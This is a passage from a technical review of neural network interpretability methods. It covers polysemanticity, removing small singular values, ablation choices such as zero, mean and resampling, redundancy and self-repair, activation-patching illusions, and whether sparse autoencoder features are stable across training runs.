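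Larger models might have a different share of interference. Turner and colleagues trained their model without weight decay and stopped while its loss was still falling, so weak harmful weights were unusually likely to remain. Some of the transcoder's features also mix several meanings, which could make connections look more useful or less useful than they are.

A weight's helpfulness is also an average over training text, and a typical weight helps on some tokens and hurts on others. A connection that is noise on ordinary text could matter a great deal on text that an attacker has chosen. Olah and colleagues mention the hypothesis that interference is one cause of adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model fail. They think researchers can probably mostly ignore interference when studying alignment, but they aren't fully convinced.

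#### Overlap as computation

*Feature Integration Spaces* (Claflin, 2026) proposes that overlap between directions, despite its drawbacks, also encodes how concepts combine, such as why surprise means something different with a birthday than with a diagnosis. To test this, Claflin trained an extra network on one layer of a 3-billion-parameter model to predict a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction error from its active latents. The network reduced the error by 23%.

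However, 95.5% of its correction came from simple weighted sums of latents, and Claflin acknowledges that a much larger dictionary might learn some of these as ordinary features. Only 4.5% came from products of latents, the part that could represent one concept changing the meaning of another. Claflin also changed one of the combination features and found an interaction between formality and emotion in the model's word choices (p = 0.027). That feature was the most sensitive of 7,500 to the experimental conditions, so this is weak evidence that such effects are common. The result is consistent with some meaningful overlap, but it doesn't explain a connection like the one from "IN" to "utions".

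### Mixed neurons that arise by accident

The usual explanation of polysemantic neurons is that a network has more features than dimensions to represent them. The 2022 paper *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* describes a trade-off between features that compete for these limited dimensions. Lecomte et al. showed in the 2024 workshop paper *What Causes Polysemanticity?* that neurons can also become polysemantic when there are enough of them for every feature to have its own, which they call incidental polysemanticity.

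Because a network's weights are random before training, one neuron will by chance respond slightly more than the others to a given feature, such as dogs. Training strengthens that response, and a penalty on total activation favours putting the whole feature on a single neuron. The neuron that responded most strongly at the start therefore usually ends up representing dogs. If it also responded most strongly to aeroplanes, it may end up representing both.

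If dogs and aeroplanes both make the neuron positive, each will show up whenever the network reads the other, and training will push one of them off the neuron. If dogs make it positive and aeroplanes make it negative, a ReLU removes the unwanted reading. Sharing the neuron then doesn't increase the loss, so there is no gradient to separate them.

The expected number of shared neurons follows from counting pairs. With $n$ features there are about $n^2/2$ pairs. With $m$ neurons, two features start out on the same neuron with probability $1/m$, and half of those pairs have opposite signs:

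$$\frac{n^2}{2} \times \frac{1}{m} \times \frac{1}{2} = \frac{n^2}{4m}$$

For 256 features, the formula predicts about 64 shared neurons in a network with 256 neurons, and about 4 in a network with 4,096. Training runs over this range of sizes matched the formula fairly well. Adding neurons makes accidental sharing rarer but doesn't eliminate it, even at sixteen neurons per feature.

The result depends heavily on the toy network seeing only one feature at a time. If dogs and aeroplanes appeared together, their positive and negative contributions would cancel, the network would lose both, and training would push the network to separate them. Most unrelated features in language rarely occur together, so the assumption has some basis, but the toy result doesn't show how many neurons in a real language model are mixed for this reason.

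Incidental polysemanticity is in one sense an accident of initialisation, since a different random start would have paired different features. But the neuron isn't noise just because its two features are unrelated. It still represents both, and ablating it would remove two features that are useful to the model.

Some neurons may also look mixed because one word can have several meanings. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) notes that earlier work didn't check whether the inputs that activate a neuron share a word. A neuron that activates on text about river banks and savings banks may be responding only to the word "bank", even though it seems to combine two unrelated concepts.

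### Removing the small parts of weight matrices

A different way to look for residue is to break up the weights themselves. Singular value decomposition writes any matrix as a sum of simple components:

$$W = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^\top$$

Each component of a matrix's singular value decomposition takes the dot product of the input with a direction $v_i$, multiplies it by the singular value $\sigma_i$, and adds the direction $u_i$, scaled by the result, to the output. For any given number of components deleted, deleting those with the smallest singular values changes the matrix least. If those components were noise, the model should work just as well without them.

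Sharma, Ash and Misra (2023), in *The Truth is in There*, found that removing parts of a model can even improve it. They deleted small components from a single layer of GPT-J, an older model with 6 billion parameters, and its accuracy on factual questions, such as what someone's mother tongue is, rose from 13.3% to 24.1%. Most of the newly correct answers were facts that rarely appear in the training data. When the researchers kept only the small components, the model tended to give a wrong answer of the right kind or a common word such as "the". They concluded that the small components add noise that can drown out a weakly learned fact.

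But the same deletion made GPT-J worse at predicting its training data. Its perplexity, which is $e$ raised to the power of the cross-entropy loss, rose from 4.8 to 5.0, an increase in loss of about 0.04 nats. So the deleted components helped with the task GPT-J was trained on, even though they hurt its accuracy on the factual questions. The benefits of deletion also varied. Llama 2 improved only from 35.6% to 37.6% on the same questions, and GPT-J didn't improve at all on another set.

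Sreeram, Maalouf and colleagues (2025), in *Compress to Impress*, made the method much cheaper. Instead of trying every matrix in turn, they calculated how the loss on a new task would respond to a small change in each singular value:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \sigma_i} = u_i^\top G\, v_i$$

Here $G$ is the ordinary gradient of the loss with respect to the whole matrix. A hundred examples were enough to choose which matrices to reduce, and accuracy rose by as much as 24.6 percentage points. Sreeram and colleagues describe what they removed as overfitting noise, but they also say that so few examples were enough because adapting to a task mostly means adapting to its prompting style. If so, some of the removed components may have poorly suited one question format while remaining useful for other text.

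#### Comparing weights with random ones

Random matrix theory offers a test for residue that doesn't depend on a choice of task. Before training, a model's weights are random numbers, and the Marchenko–Pastur law predicts the spread of singular values that a large random matrix should have. In the form that *Structure and Redundancy in Large Language Models* (2026) uses, take a matrix $X$ with $n$ rows, $p$ columns and random entries of variance $\sigma^2$, and let $c = p/n$. The eigenvalues of $X^\top X/n$, which are the squared singular values of $X$ divided by $n$, then fall between two edges:

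$$\lambda_\pm = \sigma^2\left(1 \pm \sqrt{c}\right)^2$$

With 4,096 rows, 1,024 columns and a variance of 1, the edges are 0.25 and 2.25. An eigenvalue of 3 would be too large to be random, and one of 0.1 too small. Researchers call the values between the edges the bulk and those outside the edges outliers.

*Structure and Redundancy in Large Language Models* mostly treats the bulk as noise and the large outliers as signal. *Pruning Deep Neural Networks via the Marchenko–Pastur Distribution* (2026) also splits each weight matrix into a random part and a structured part to decide how much to remove, but it presents the split as a modelling device rather than a fact about trained networks. That caution is sensible because the Marchenko–Pastur law describes what random weights look like, and useful weights may look similar.

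Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2024) combined the comparison with ablation in *Small Singular Values Matter*. They divided the singular values of each matrix into ten equal groups by size, then removed one group at a time from all matrices of the same type in a small Pythia model. Removing the largest values did the most damage, as expected. But in the MLP matrices, removing the smallest tenth did more damage than removing some of the middle groups. The smallest values also fell below the random range. Their directions lined up with directions along which the model's activations vary, and in some matrices this alignment appeared only late in training.

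A component with a small singular value can matter because its effect also depends on the input. If a component has a singular value of 0.2 and the input usually has a strength of 50 along its direction, it contributes 10 to the output. A component with a singular value of 2 contributes only 2 if the input's usual strength along its direction is 1. Deleting components by singular value alone would remove the first component before the second, even though the first contributes more.

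Staats and colleagues thought fine-tuning (further training on a specific task) explained why Sharma and colleagues had seen benefits from deleting small components. They took a BERT model and removed the smallest tenth of its singular values either before or after fine-tuning it to answer yes-or-no questions. Removing them before fine-tuning did not clearly change the final accuracy, but removing them afterwards sharply reduced it. They concluded that small singular values become important mainly through fine-tuning.

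Another possible explanation is that the model that lost its small components first could have repaired the damage during fine-tuning, while the other model was not fine-tuned after losing them. The Pythia experiment also found that small components mattered without any fine-tuning. So it seems safer to conclude that fine-tuning can make a model rely on small components than that they were useless before.

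#### Newer tests on larger models

In *Spectral Outliers Reveal Dominant Learned Structure in Transformer Attention*, Dewage, Pensky and colleagues (2026) ran similar tests on the attention matrices of models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They removed either the large outliers or a random selection from the bulk, then evaluated the models on three multiple-choice benchmarks. HellaSwag involves choosing the most plausible continuation of a passage, MMLU covers academic and professional subjects, and PIQA tests common sense about physical objects. Guessing would score about 25% on HellaSwag and MMLU and about 50% on PIQA.

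| Model | Singular values removed | HellaSwag | MMLU | PIQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | all 112,458 large outliers | 81.4% → 25.6% | 62.7% → 26.9% | 82.3% → 50.8% |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 186,273 from the bulk | 76.0% → 71.0% | 45.8% → 32.9% | 79.0% → 75.2% |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 7,013 from the bulk of the value matrices | 82.1% → 64.9% | 66.0% → 25.4% | 81.2% → 77.9% |

Removing the outliers reduced Mistral-7B almost to guessing, which is strong evidence that they hold much of what attention has learned. But the bulk also mattered. When bulk was removed instead, LLaMA-2-7B lost only about a tenth of its advantage over guessing on HellaSwag but more than half on MMLU, so a researcher who tested only HellaSwag might have called most of the bulk noise.

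The LLaMA-3-8B result fits that reading even less well. The model's value matrices, which determine what information attention moves between tokens, have few outliers. Removing 7,013 singular values that looked random reduced its MMLU score to the level of guessing. The comparison between outliers and bulk is imperfect, since Dewage and colleagues removed outliers and bulk values from different models and didn't try many random selections from the bulk. Still, we clearly can't assume that a singular value inside the random range does nothing.

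Weights can be entirely random and still be needed. Staats and colleagues also trained two small networks to sort images into ten classes. They trained one normally and froze the first two layers of the other at their initial random values. The normal network reached 53.5% accuracy and the partly frozen one reached 46%. The researchers then deleted 80% of the singular values in the first two layers of each network. The normal network still scored 50%, but the partly frozen one fell to chance because its later layers had learned to depend on the random weights in the first two.

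## What it means for a feature to be necessary

The partly frozen image network needed its random weights, but sorting the images didn't require them, because the normally trained network did it better. A claim that a feature is necessary is therefore incomplete until it specifies what the feature is necessary for. Researchers run together at least five properties:

- A feature contributes to an output if changing the feature changes the output, however slightly.
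- A feature is individually necessary if removing it alone makes the model clearly worse at a task.
- A group of features is jointly necessary if removing the whole group makes the model clearly worse, even if removing any one member does nothing.
- A feature is used in normal running if the values it takes on ordinary inputs affect the output, through connections that are active on those inputs.
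- A feature is necessary for the task if every network that does the task equally well has it.

A feature can have some of these properties without the others. A spare unit that takes over only when another fails is not used in normal operation, but the two may be jointly necessary. A feature can also be individually necessary in one model and absent from another that performs just as well. Researchers need to know which opaque features an existing model uses if they are trying to describe it, and whether the task requires such features if they hope to build a model without them.

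### Measuring what an ablation changes

For a group of components $S$, the ablation effect is the difference between two average losses:

$$\Delta(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[L(x;\ S\ \text{replaced})\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[L(x)\big]$$

A positive value means that the model got worse. Instead of the loss, many studies use the gap between the model's scores for the right answer and one wrong answer. Either way, the researcher must choose a replacement for the original activation. Zero ablation uses 0, mean ablation uses the average activation over some collection of text, and resampling uses the activation from a different input.

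Suppose a neuron's activation is 5 on true statements and 3 on false ones. Mean ablation sets it to 4, which removes the distinction. Resampling sets it to 5 or 3 regardless of the statement. Zero ablation sets it to a value lower than the neuron ever takes, so if later layers treat low values as a sign of falsehood, they receive a stronger sign than any false statement would produce. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put all these choices on one scale:

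$$\lambda = \frac{2(m - v)}{c}$$

Here $v$ is the substituted value, $m$ is the midpoint between the neuron's values on a matched pair of statements, and $c$ is its value on the other statement minus its value on this one. For a true statement in the example, $m = 4$ and $c = -2$. Leaving the neuron alone gives a dose of 1, mean ablation gives 0, and substituting the value for a false statement gives −1. Zero ablation gives −4.

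For this reason, *Circuit Breaking* (2023) describes the mean as a better stand-in for withheld information. Zero is more reasonable for a sparse autoencoder's latents, which are usually zero. But *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) points out that mean ablation and resampling delete only the information that varies across the chosen inputs. If every prompt is in English, neither method will remove a signal that means "this text is English", however much the model relies on it.

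In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) found a case where the methods give completely different results. Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, answered questions about capital cities by choosing between two options. Yavuz selected the 12 neurons whose removal did the most damage. Setting them to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons barely changed it. The selected neurons also had similar effects on reworded and new questions. Yet replacing their activations with those from other capital questions, or with the average activation, changed almost nothing.

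This happened because the neurons were nearly constant. Their activations were typically about 2.5 in magnitude and differed by only 0.12 from their average on other questions. Zero ablation correctly showed that the model needed that steady level, while resampling correctly gave no sign that the neurons carried information about Paris or any other particular answer. The same distinction matters for massive activations, which are also nearly constant.

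Ablation can also cause damage mostly unrelated to lost information. In *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024) distinguish the loss of what a component supplied from the disturbance caused by an unusual value. They replaced a random half of the individual numbers inside the attention heads of several models and measured how often each model's top prediction was correct. "Peak ablation" in the table means replacing each number with its most common value.

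| Replacement | OPT 1.3B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.1% | 60.1% |
| Peak | 44.5% | 51.3% |
| Mean | 42.4% | 49.7% |
| Zero | 41.8% | 48.0% |
| Resampling from random inputs | 26.0–29.9% | 17.9–27.0% |

The random inputs were character strings, token strings and machine-generated text, so this resampling was harsher than Yavuz's. The ranking of ablation methods also varies between models. In *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) found that mean ablation damaged their image networks more than zero ablation did.

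*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) searches for the constant that reduces the model's performance least, instead of choosing between zero and the mean. If performance still falls sharply with that constant, the choice of constant can't explain the drop. A simpler precaution is to repeat the experiment with a second method, as *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) did by following zero ablation with mean ablation.

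### A unit that carries only noise

A small calculation shows how a unit can be necessary even though it contains no information about the answer. Let $s$ be a signal with variance 1 and $n$ be independent noise with variance 4, both with an average of zero. Unit A carries $s + n$, unit B carries only $n$, and the network's output is A minus B:

$$(s + n) - n = s$$

The output is exactly right. B has zero correlation with the signal, so a search for units that track the signal would exclude it, and a researcher looking at B alone would correctly describe it as noise. But without B, the output is $s + n$, and the signal accounts for only a fifth of its variance of 5.

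| Change | Output | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| None | $s$ | 0 |
| B set to zero | $s + n$ | 4 |
| B resampled | $s + n - n'$ | 8 |
| A set to zero | $-n$ | 5 |
| Both set to zero | $0$ | 1 |

Resampling doubles the error because it leaves the original noise in place and adds a second, unrelated noise term, $n'$. Mean ablation gives the same result as zero ablation because B's average is zero. Removing both units does less harm than removing either one alone, so the damage from an ablation does not measure how much information the removed part held.

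Most of the damage from removing B occurs because the rest of the network is set up to work with it. If the network could be adjusted after losing B, the best output would be a fifth of A, and the error would fall from 4 to 0.8. A different network that received $s$ directly would need neither unit. B is therefore individually necessary in this network and used in normal running, but the task doesn't require it. Latents that cancel each other have a similar structure, except that the dictionary may have created both of them.

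### Two copies of the same unit

Redundancy causes the opposite problem. Suppose the signal is either 0 or 1, units C and D both copy it, and the output is C + D, capped at 1. When the signal is 1, setting either unit to zero leaves the output at 1, but setting both to zero makes it 0. Someone who zeroed one unit at a time would conclude that the network needed neither.

Zeroing C or D alone doesn't change the output because the output has a ceiling. If the output were the average of C and D, zeroing one would halve it. The result also depends on the type of ablation. If the signal is 1 half the time, resampling C alone makes the output wrong on a quarter of inputs, those where the signal is 0 and the substituted value is 1.

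Philosophers call an effect overdetermined when it has several causes, each sufficient on its own. In a related case, preemption, one cause acts and a backup would have acted in its absence. *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality* (Dyrkolbotn, 2017) formally defines both terms. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) argues that interpretability researchers miss such causes because they rely on a counterfactual test, which counts something as a cause only if the effect would not have happened without it.

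Mueller also shows that this kind of dependence doesn't always pass along a chain. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The hiker's survival depended on ducking, and the ducking depended on the boulder, but the hiker would also have survived without the boulder. Similarly, an output can depend on one feature, and that feature on an earlier one, without the output depending on the earlier feature.

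This affected an earlier analysis of how Pythia-70M, a very small language model, continues numbered lists. The analysis found a feature for the next item in a sequence, but none of the features that feed into it. Mueller measured effects on that feature instead of on the final answer, and found detectors for individual numbers, lists of numbers and increasing sequences.

#### Testing features together

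The obvious remedy for redundancy is to remove several components at once. In *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer*, Oskin (2026) trained a language model with 125 million parameters in which some units compute explicit combinations such as "A and not B". One readable unit distinguished common function words from content words, and other units carried the same distinction. Removing that one unit changed the loss by less than 0.001 nats, which would normally suggest that it was unimportant. But removing the corresponding direction from the whole layer's output raised the loss 148 times as much as removing a random direction of the same size.

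Similarly, removing the logic units from any one of the deeper layers did little damage, but removing them from all twelve layers raised the loss by 5.16 nats, while the separate effects add up to only about 3.5. Removing an equal number of ordinary units from every layer raised the loss by 4.63 nats, so most of this interaction was not specific to logic units. A set of weak neuron activations could likewise be essential even if each one is negligible.

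A joint test has to remove components that could replace one another. Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, studied GPT-2 small on sentences such as "When Ann and Tom arrived, Tom handed the book to", where the next word should be "Ann". Munigety used a sparse autoencoder to find features that were strongly active when a particular name was the answer. On sentences where a feature's name was the answer, removing that feature reduced the gap between the model's scores for the right and wrong names by an average of 0.67, from about 3.7. Removing it had almost no effect on other sentences. With fifteen such features removed at once, the model was still right 98.4% of the time. Munigety concludes that the features contribute but are not necessary, and that the network has redundant pathways.

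The joint result is weaker evidence of redundancy than it looks. The ten strongest features each helped with a different name, and the sentences used sixteen names. If each feature mattered only for its own name, with no redundancy, removing those ten should reduce the average gap by about $0.67 \times 10/16 \approx 0.42$, and the measured reduction was 0.39. For any one sentence, removing ten features was much like removing one or none. A better test would remove every feature that helps with the same name. Accuracy is also an insensitive measure here, because a gap of 3.7 can shrink by 0.67 without changing the answer.

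Two of Munigety's other findings are more informative about opaque features. The features that distinguished their names most sharply tended to have smaller effects when removed ($r = -0.56$), although with ten features a correlation that strong would appear by chance about 9% of the time. When the sentences had a different form, the features stayed active, but the average effect of removing one fell from 0.89 to 0.42. A reliable description of when a feature is active can therefore be a poor guide to how much the model depends on it.

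#### More than one group can change the answer

Even a convincing ablation of a group of neurons doesn't show that no other group matters. In his essay on readable neurons, Cammarata removed 18 neurons connected with *The Lion King* from Qwen3-32B, and the model's answer to a riddle changed from "Scar" to "Simba". Yavuz tested similar two-step questions in three smaller models. For each question, he chose 12 neurons and replaced their activations with the ones they had when the model was given only the first step, such as who the main character of *The Lion King* is. This changed the preferred answer to the first step's answer in 28 of 32 cases, while replacing 12 random neurons never did.

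Twelve neurons have only 4,096 subsets, so Yavuz tested them all. A few neurons were often enough to change the model's answer, and sometimes just one was. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change the answer. This was more common when the model had been less sure of its original answer. It happened in 13 of the 15 cases below a certain margin and in 4 of the 13 above it. Yavuz chose that margin after seeing some of the results, so the pattern needs to be tested on new cases.

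Disturbing just one of these subsets changes the answer, so they are not spare copies like C and D. A narrow preference for "Scar" can be easy to overturn in several ways. Replacing the neurons' activations with those from an unrelated two-step question also did considerable damage, so part of the effect came from disruption rather than from information about Simba. It would be too strong to conclude that these neurons produce the answer, since a different selection could have supported the same claim about other neurons.

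### When other parts seem to compensate

Removing a component sometimes does less damage than expected because other components compensate. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when researchers disabled one attention layer during factual recall, another attention layer increased its effect. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) extends the finding to individual attention heads in several models, and to text from across the pretraining data. The compensation was partial and noisy, and varied from head to head. When it occurs, the damage from ablation underestimates what the removed component was doing.

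Self-repair is puzzling because a model never loses a layer in ordinary use, so it is unclear why training would prepare it for that loss. Ahmad and colleagues propose that often nothing is being repaired. Suppose one unit adds 10 to the score for "True", and a later unit reads the first unit's output and subtracts 4, for a total of 6. Removing the first unit takes away the 10, but also the −4, because the second unit subtracts only in response to the first. The score therefore falls by 6 instead of 10. The second unit seems to have compensated for the loss, but it is computing the same function as before.

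An ordinary ablation can't distinguish this from a backup that switches on, because it tests only one replacement value. Ahmad and colleagues instead varied the strength of the signal in steps. They used four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, which judged whether statements were true. In each model, one or two neurons carried slightly more than half of the effect on the answer. If a later component had contribution $E$ when those neurons were at dose $\lambda$, a standing relationship should give a straight line:

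$$E(\lambda) = a + \gamma\lambda$$

A backup that switches on should stay flat until the signal drops below some level. Of the 81 later directions that Ahmad and colleagues tested, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. The slope was negative in 52, meaning the direction opposed the main neurons, and positive in 16. Lines fitted at three doses also predicted the results at intermediate doses fairly well, explaining 65% to 91% of the variation depending on the model.

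The study covers one task, and the researchers chose directions that promote or suppress words related to truth and falsehood, so the ratio of 52 to 16 may not hold for other tasks or directions. Other tasks may contain real backups. But for these directions, the evidence favours constant opposition over backups that stay inactive until needed.

Such counterweights are easy to mistake for harmful noise, because removing one from the intact model widens the gap in favour of the right answer. Removing it could still raise the cross-entropy loss if the counterweight was stopping the model from being overconfident. Measuring the loss as well as the gap would help to distinguish a useful counterweight from harmful noise.

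### Effects that the model would not normally produce

Some interventions change an output by putting the model into a state that no input produces. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) compares natural activations with those produced by three common methods, including reconstruction with sparse autoencoders. All three methods moved activations further from the natural distribution than natural samples are from one another. An intervention can therefore have the expected effect on behaviour without recreating the state that normally causes that behaviour.

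In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) give the example of a small network that takes a number $x$, stores it in three hidden units as $(x, 0, x)$, and calculates its output with weights $(0, 2, 1)$. The first unit has no connection to the output and the second is always zero, so the output, $0 + 0 + x = x$, comes entirely from the third.

Researchers often test a direction by activation patching, which copies the activation along that direction from a second input. For a direction $v$ of length 1, the patched state is

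$$h_{\text{patched}} = h + \big((h' - h)\cdot v\big)\,v$$

If the first input is 1 and the second is 5, then $h = (1, 0, 1)$ and $h' = (5, 0, 5)$. Patching the third unit gives $(1, 0, 5)$ and an output of 5, as expected. Patching along a mixture of the first two units, $v = (1, 1, 0)/\sqrt2$, gives $(3, 2, 1)$, and the output is also $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$. This happens because the patch takes the difference between the inputs in the first unit, which the output ignores, and converts it into activity in the second unit, which is zero on every real input. The mixture therefore controls the output perfectly even though the network never uses it.

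Makelov and colleagues found what looked like the same effect in GPT-2 small, on the task of choosing between two names. They used distributed alignment search, which trains a direction so that patching it has the desired effect. Patching one such direction in an MLP layer reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%, but patching the whole layer, which contains that direction, increased the preference by 8%. When the researchers removed the part of the direction that the layer's output weights ignore, the reduction fell to 13.5%. In the same test, the effect of a direction in the residual stream fell only from 140.7% to 127.5%.

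In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object that the MLP direction changed the model's actual answer at most 4.2% of the time, which they consider a failure to find anything. They also argue that the test would reject the toy network's third unit, which everyone agrees is genuine. Dropping the ignored part of the third unit's direction leaves $(0,\ 0.4,\ 0.2)$, and patching along this remainder gives an output of only 1.8.

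However, the 1.8 comes from using the remainder at its reduced length. The patching formula requires rescaling it to length 1, which gives 5 again, but the rescaled remainder of the misleading mixture also gives 5. Because the toy network has only one output, every remainder lies along the same line, so we can't use this network to tell whether the test distinguishes genuine directions from misleading ones. Wu and colleagues argue more broadly that such effects are ordinary facts about the geometry of activations and should not count as illusions.

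*Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) gives a more general account, proving that for small changes, the effects of patching perpendicular parts of a state add up to the effect of patching the whole. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest pushes the output in the opposite direction. If that approximation held in the GPT-2 case, the rest of the MLP layer would contribute about −55 percentage points. Makelov and colleagues had noted an equivalent description, in which two parts of the layer normally cancel, but considered it implausible that nearly every such layer would contain such a pair.

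Tanyel and Ayvaz trace most of the excess to how researchers train the direction. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, replacing the whole final state of a film review changed the model's verdict exactly as much as replacing the review itself. A direction trained with the usual objective, which rewards larger effects, changed it three times as much. Across fourteen models, directions trained instead to match the effect of replacing the input came close to doing so. A learned direction that changes the output a lot may contribute to it in some sense, but the size of the change is poor evidence that the model uses the direction when it runs normally.

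### What one network needs and what any network needs

Long before sparse autoencoders, researchers tested whether readable units matter more than confusing ones. Morcos and colleagues measured how strongly each unit in an image network preferred one class of image:

$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{\text{rest}}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{\text{rest}}}$$

Here $\mu_{\max}$ is the unit's average activation on the class that activates it most, and $\mu_{\text{rest}}$ is its average on all the others. A unit that averages 0.9 on cats and 0.1 on everything else scores 0.8, and one that responds equally to every class scores 0. The researchers then set units to zero one at a time and recorded the effect on the loss.

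In a small network that classified handwritten digits, a unit's selectivity had almost no relationship with the damage caused by removing it (a rank correlation of 0.095). In networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the correlation was −0.428, so removing the more selective units tended to do less damage. Early layers accounted for most of this correlation, and later layers showed no relationship. In a larger network trained on ImageNet, removing selective units did no more damage than removing the others.

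Units that respond to many classes were therefore at least as important as those that are easy to label. But class selectivity captures only one way a unit can be easy to interpret. A unit that detects fur is simple to describe, but it would have a low selectivity score because it responds to cats, dogs and bears. Morcos and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't measure selectivity for features like this. The pooled CIFAR-10 correlation may also partly reflect depth, since units in early layers were both less selective and more damaging to remove.

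The same study shows that networks that do the same task can differ in how much they depend on individual units. Among 200 networks with the same architecture and training data, the five that generalised best to new images tolerated the loss of units better than the five that generalised worst. Networks that had to memorise random labels tolerated it even less.

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, point out that ablation can't show whether a network needs to learn selective units. It shows only what happens when a unit is removed from a network that developed around it, as with unit B above. Ablation results can also mislead when several units share a property, or when the damage is uneven. The paper cites a 2018 study by Zhou and colleagues in which removing selective units made networks worse at particular classes but better at others, often leaving overall accuracy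 unchanged.

So they changed the training instead, by adding the average selectivity of the network's units, $\mu_{SI}$, to the loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{cross-entropy}} - \alpha\,\mu_{SI}$$

A negative $\alpha$ discourages selective units and a positive one encourages them. On CIFAR-10, the researchers could reduce average selectivity by a factor of about 2.5 without affecting accuracy, and by a factor of about 20 with a drop of about 2% in accuracy. On Tiny ImageNet, a harder set of photographs, reducing selectivity improved accuracy by more than 2%. Every network they tested performed worse when they increased selectivity.

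Leavitt and Morcos also checked whether the networks had kept their selectivity in combinations of units, where the penalty might not reduce it, and found that it had fallen there too. The results are strong evidence that these tasks don't require the usual amount of class selectivity, though the 2% drop in accuracy leaves open whether a network can do equally well with almost none. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) argues more generally that researchers too often assume, without testing, that a striking property of a single neuron matters to the network.

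The most direct way to test whether a task requires an opaque feature is to retrain a network without it. Architectures that work without massive activations provide this kind of evidence. A single network that performs equally well without the feature is enough to show that the task does not require it. Failing to train such a network is weaker evidence that the feature is necessary, because a different architecture or training method might succeed.

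## Features produced by the dictionary and not by the model

If a latent reflects something in the model, a second dictionary trained on the same model from a different random start should contain it too. Training another dictionary takes much less compute than retraining the language model to see whether it can do without the feature. As a second control, researchers use the same method to train a dictionary on a network with random weights, which can't have learned any of the features the dictionary finds.

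### Training the dictionary again

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on the same activations in the same order, changing only the SAEs' random initial weights. They then paired each latent in one run with a latent in the other to make the pairs as similar as possible, as measured by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. A latent counted as shared if it had the same partner by its encoder weights and by its decoder direction, with a similarity of at least 0.7 on both. Directions with a similarity of 0.7 are about 45 degrees apart, which is much closer than random directions usually are in 768 dimensions, where their similarity rarely exceeds 0.1.

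Two runs on Pythia-160M, a small model, shared 42% of their roughly 33,000 latents. Two runs on Llama 3 8B, with a dictionary of 131,000 latents, shared 30%.

Perhaps the model simply has more features than the dictionary has room for, and each run finds a different selection. The simplest version of this explanation doesn't fit the other results. Paulo and Belrose trained nine dictionaries on Pythia-160M, and about 35% of the latents in a typical run had no match in any of the other eight. If every latent had the same 42% chance of recurring in each new run, only $0.58^8 \approx 1\%$ would be missing from all eight. So some latents recur nearly every time, and others almost never do. A larger dictionary should also cover more of a fixed stock of features, and two large dictionaries should therefore agree better than two small ones, but the overlap fell as the dictionaries grew. (Larger dictionaries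 might be reaching further into a long list of rare features, so a more complicated version could survive.)

Shared latents were easier to describe on average, but many unshared latents also had good descriptions. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its description scored 0.865 out of 1, although its similarity to its partner in the other run was only about 0.10. Paulo and Belrose concluded that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up the activations but should not be taken for a complete list of what the model uses.

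The share of unstable latents depends on the dictionary. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK dictionaries on one layer of GPT-2 and matched latents across runs with a looser rule, comparing only decoder directions. About 52% of latents recurred in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% recurred in at most 5% of them. Ten times as much training lowered the second figure only to about 8%, where it levelled off. Dictionaries trained with the older penalty on the sum of the latents' values had almost no unstable latents but reconstructed the activations less well.

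### Training a dictionary on a random network

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied the second control to Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In one version they replaced every weight matrix with random numbers of the same mean and variance as the original. In another they kept the trained token embeddings and randomised the rest, and in a third they used the model's weights from before training. They trained SAEs on each version, had a language model describe a sample of latents, and tested whether it could use the descriptions to tell correctly marked tokens from wrongly marked ones.

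In the largest model, descriptions of latents from the random networks scored about as well as descriptions of latents from the trained one. The gap was wider in the smallest model. Bricken and colleagues had earlier found that such scores distinguished a trained one-layer transformer from a random one. Scores fell almost to chance only when Heap and colleagues gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared.

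That last result suggests that the descriptions were picking up which token came in. A random network still carries that information forward, so a latent can be active on one word and have an accurate description without the network having learned anything. Heap and colleagues checked how widely each latent's activity was spread over different tokens. In the trained models it was spread more widely in later layers, as one would expect if those layers held more abstract features. In the random networks most latents stayed tied to one or a few tokens. Heap and colleagues claim only that a high average score is not evidence that a dictionary has found something the model learned. Dictionaries may still find learned features in trained models.

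#### The dead salmon

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found spots in the salmon's brain whose activity seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures. The neuroscientists had tested a very large number of spots without correcting for the number of tests. At the usual 5% threshold, about 50 of every 1,000 spots with no real signal will look significant by chance.

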